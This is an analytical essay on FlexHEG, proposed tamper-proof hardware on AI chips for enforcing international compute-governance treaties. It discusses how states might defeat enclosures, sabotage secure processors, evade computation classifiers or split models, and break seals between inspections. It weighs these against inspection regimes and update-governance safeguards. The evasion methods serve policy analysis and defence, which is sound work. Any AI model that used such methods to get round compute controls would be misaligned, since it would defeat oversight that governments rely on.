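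Other teams are working on the enclosure. In a job advertisement on the forum LessWrong, jonathan h says TamperSec is developing enclosures meant to prevent even nanometre-scale changes to AI chips. A team in PL Network's directory reports that it has demonstrated prototypes of tamper-proof computing hardware and raised an unstated amount of philanthropic seed funding. A talk at the security conference BSides Las Vegas (2025) presented a way to protect AI chips and described it as suitable for immediate use. All of these accounts come from the developers themselves. A report from an outside team that had tried to break in would be much better evidence.

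*Technical Options* estimates that developing a working FlexHEG would cost $10 million to $100 million. Its estimates for the four main projects total roughly 40 to 90 person-years, excluding the work of combining the parts. The development cost is small compared with the $3 billion price of 100,000 AI chips, so lack of funds is a poor reason not to attempt it.

However, FlexHEG is behind schedule, and the complete device is still only a design. Its designers wanted it to be ready for large-scale deployment by 2027, in time for the data centres that companies are building this decade. In mid-2025, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) still called FlexHEGs "conceptual hardware modules", and in April 2026 Ansari classed them among mechanisms without working prototypes.

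### Why certified security modules are an imperfect model

The closest existing products are hardware security modules, which protect encryption keys. The strictest level of the American FIPS 140 standard covers enclosures that respond to tampering. Four devices certified at this level were on sale in April 2025, from IBM and Private Machines. One of Private Machines' products is a whole server, according to HashiCorp's *Private Machines* page, so these enclosures can protect more than a small card.

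A security module can protect its owner's secrets by erasing them, but an AI chip is valuable for its ability to compute and might still work after losing its keys, so FlexHEG needs a way to disable the chip itself. One proposal is to encrypt firmware that the chip needs to run, using a key that is erased if someone opens the enclosure. But an attacker who obtained the unencrypted firmware once, perhaps from an employee of the manufacturer, could use it on every chip.

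The attacker also has more chances to practise. A thief may have only one security module, whereas a government with 100,000 AI chips could ruin 1,000 of them while learning to open the rest. In 2024, Petrie and colleagues considered it unclear whether a state could defeat the best enclosures. A year later, *Technical Options* judged that states probably could, but was unable to estimate the cost per device.

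If opening each enclosure took a specialist one week, a government would need about 200 person-years to unlock 10,000 chips. But if its laboratory work revealed a flaw in the secure processor's firmware, it might be able to unlock all its chips with software. Protecting chips from a state that has them in its own laboratory remains an open research problem.

### Checking for changes made at the factory

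Governments would also have to trust that the secure processor contained no hidden functions. With an open-source design, inspectors could pick finished chips at random, take them apart and compare the circuits with the published plans. If a factory had altered every chip, inspecting one could reveal the change. If it had altered one in 1,000, inspectors would have to destroy about 3,000 chips to have a 95 per cent chance that at least one was altered, and they would still have to recognise the change.

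Comparing the finished device with its published design cannot reveal a weakness in the design itself. A state that helped design the device might place two circuits so that one disturbs the other under rare conditions, or choose an enclosure that a particular kind of laser can defeat. *Technical Options* expresses doubt that anyone could rule out such weaknesses with confidence.

Two measures would make sabotage harder. Designers could build the secure processor with programmable chips called FPGAs, whose function is set after they are made. Their regular structure is easier to inspect, and the manufacturer would find it harder to predict which circuits the secure processor will use. Alternatively, each enclosure could contain three secure processors from different manufacturers, and two would have to agree before the AI chip could proceed, so one altered processor could not approve a forbidden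 job alone.

Someone could also steal AI chips on their way from the factory, before they are enclosed with a secure processor. The 2024 memo did not cover this problem. Manufacturers could pair each AI chip with one secure processor so that the chip won't run without that processor, but this requires changing the AI chip. Petrie and colleagues think random inspections and other monitoring could secure the supply chain well enough, but they don't work out the details. If the suspected saboteur is a state involved in designing or making a chip, proving that the finished chip has no hidden changes remains an open research problem.

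### Recognising a forbidden computation

A secure processor can enforce a training cap just by counting, but to enforce a ban on reinforcement learning above a certain size, it would have to identify what kind of work the AI chip is doing. Each chip receives a stream of instructions to multiply blocks of numbers, and these can look much the same whatever the purpose. The difference may show only in how thousands of chips use each other's results.

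*Technical Options* proposes that developers declare every operation as the chip performs it. The secure processor would rerun a random sample of operations to check the declarations, and record which results each operation used. If each chip performed ten operations per second and each record was 1 kilobyte, a cluster of 100,000 chips would produce 1 gigabyte of records per second, or 86 terabytes a day. A secure processor could not store all of that, so the processors would have to work together to summarise the records. Summarising is simple for a FLOP count, but other rules need their own methods.

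Checking a program before it runs would prevent violations instead of recording them. But Rice's theorem, a mathematical result, shows that no general method can determine from a program's code what it will do in every case. Rules could limit developers to simpler programs whose steps are fixed in advance, though this would exclude many current models, whose steps depend on the data.

The secure processor could also use a classifier that looks for suspicious patterns. A government could keep changing its program until the classifier accepted it, but inspectors could later run an improved classifier on the old records. Cheating would therefore be riskier for a government that wanted to keep it secret than for one that did not mind discovery.

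Petrie and colleagues warn that developers could avoid limits on model size by building one system from several networks that exchange little data. They give the example of mixture-of-experts models, which send each input only to the parts best suited to it. The warning applies better to networks trained separately. In most current mixture-of-experts models, the parts are trained together and constantly exchange data, and a secure processor on the link could detect this.

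Some rules depend on facts outside the computation. A model that searches software for flaws may do the same calculations whether its user wants to repair the flaws or exploit them.

### Whether seals and inspectors would be enough

Ansari argues that hardware for compute governance should be tamper-evident, like the IAEA's safeguards for nuclear material, and need not be tamper-proof. Tamper-evident hardware would not need batteries or self-destruct mechanisms, and data centres could start with seals, locks and the cameras they already have. In *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, Aarne (2025) proposes linking the chips' attestation reports to tamper-evident cameras and access records, so that outsiders can check the building and its software together.

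Seals do not have to be perfect to deter large-scale cheating. Researchers have reportedly defeated some Cold War seals, but a government would have to defeat the seals on thousands of chips without leaving traces. If it tampered with 10,000 of 100,000 chips, and inspectors recognised only half of the broken seals they examined, checking 59 chips at random would still give them a 95 per cent chance of detecting the tampering. But sampling is useless if the government has a method that leaves no trace.

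Inspectors would have less time to respond to a violation involving enclosed processors than to one involving nuclear material. Inspectors who find that uranium is missing may still have time to act before anyone turns it into a weapon. A large cluster can finish a forbidden training run in a month, and its owner can copy the weights to another site within hours. If inspectors came every three months, a government could break the seals after one visit and finish training before the next. Continuous video or a regular signal from each enclosure would let inspectors detect a violation sooner.

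Detection also has to come early enough to make cheating unattractive. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes a simple model in which an agreement is stable under three conditions: early detection keeps a cheat's chance of winning the AI race at or below 75 per cent, racing carries at least a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe, and winning is worth no more than about 1.5 times as much as the existing balance of power. If losing and catastrophe both count as zero, cheating is then worth

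0.75 × 0.9 × 1.5 ≈ 1.0,

about the same as compliance. A government that was surer of winning, or less worried about catastrophe, would have a reason to cheat. The model is useful mainly for showing what the argument depends on, since nobody can measure these numbers.

Frequent checks could therefore make tamper evidence sufficient for a treaty, but not if a government expels the inspectors and keeps the chips. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) combines tamper-proof cameras, inspectors and features in the chips. If these gave too little assurance, the chips would have to stay off, and inspectors or other approved checks would confirm that they were off. This is a sensible fallback, but it still relies on the government letting the inspectors in.

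The network tap that Cankaya and colleagues propose for the edge of a data centre could support a treaty without requiring an enclosure around each chip.

### Who would control the rules

If every powerful AI chip had to obey an updatable program, whoever controlled the updates would have great power over AI. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* acknowledges that such a worldwide system would have "significant potential for abuse". For example, a government could use it to restrict competitors or political opponents under the pretext of safety.

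The main proposed safeguard is to require several governments to sign each update. Its value depends on the voting rules, because an update can change who votes. If any three of five governments could approve any update, they could remove the other two. Requiring unanimity for changes to the list of voters would prevent this, but would also let any one government block new members. *Technical Options* allows for different majorities for different kinds of update.

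Another safeguard is a basic set of rules that owners can always return to, such as a limit on how many chips may work together. This would protect them from updates that keep getting stricter. But if someone found a security flaw in the basic version, nobody could fix it without the owners' cooperation. If the basic version allowed too much, it would also make the other rules pointless.

Petrie and colleagues also suggest legal or constitutional limits on what the rules may cover. They would apply the system only to data-centre chips and publish all its code, and no device would send information without its owner's permission. They argue that governments could already achieve similar control by restricting AI chip sales to licensed cloud companies and requiring those companies to monitor their customers. That is true within one country, but a shared update system could extend such control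 across borders.

The safeguards would not protect all countries equally. A state that makes its own advanced chips could leave the system by producing new ones without secure processors, while a state that imports its chips would have to follow the rules or go without them. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of mechanisms for international agreements, does not analyze such questions of sovereignty, but they may determine whether importing countries accept the hardware.

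FlexHEG could also work without enforcement. The secure processor would sign statements about the chip's work but never block it, and governments would respond to violations themselves. This version would lack the automatic cap, but it would also remove the power to shut down other countries' chips remotely. It would be easier to build, because tamper-evident enclosures would be enough and a false alarm would lead to an inspection instead of a ruined chip. It is probably the better choice for a first agreement between rival governments.
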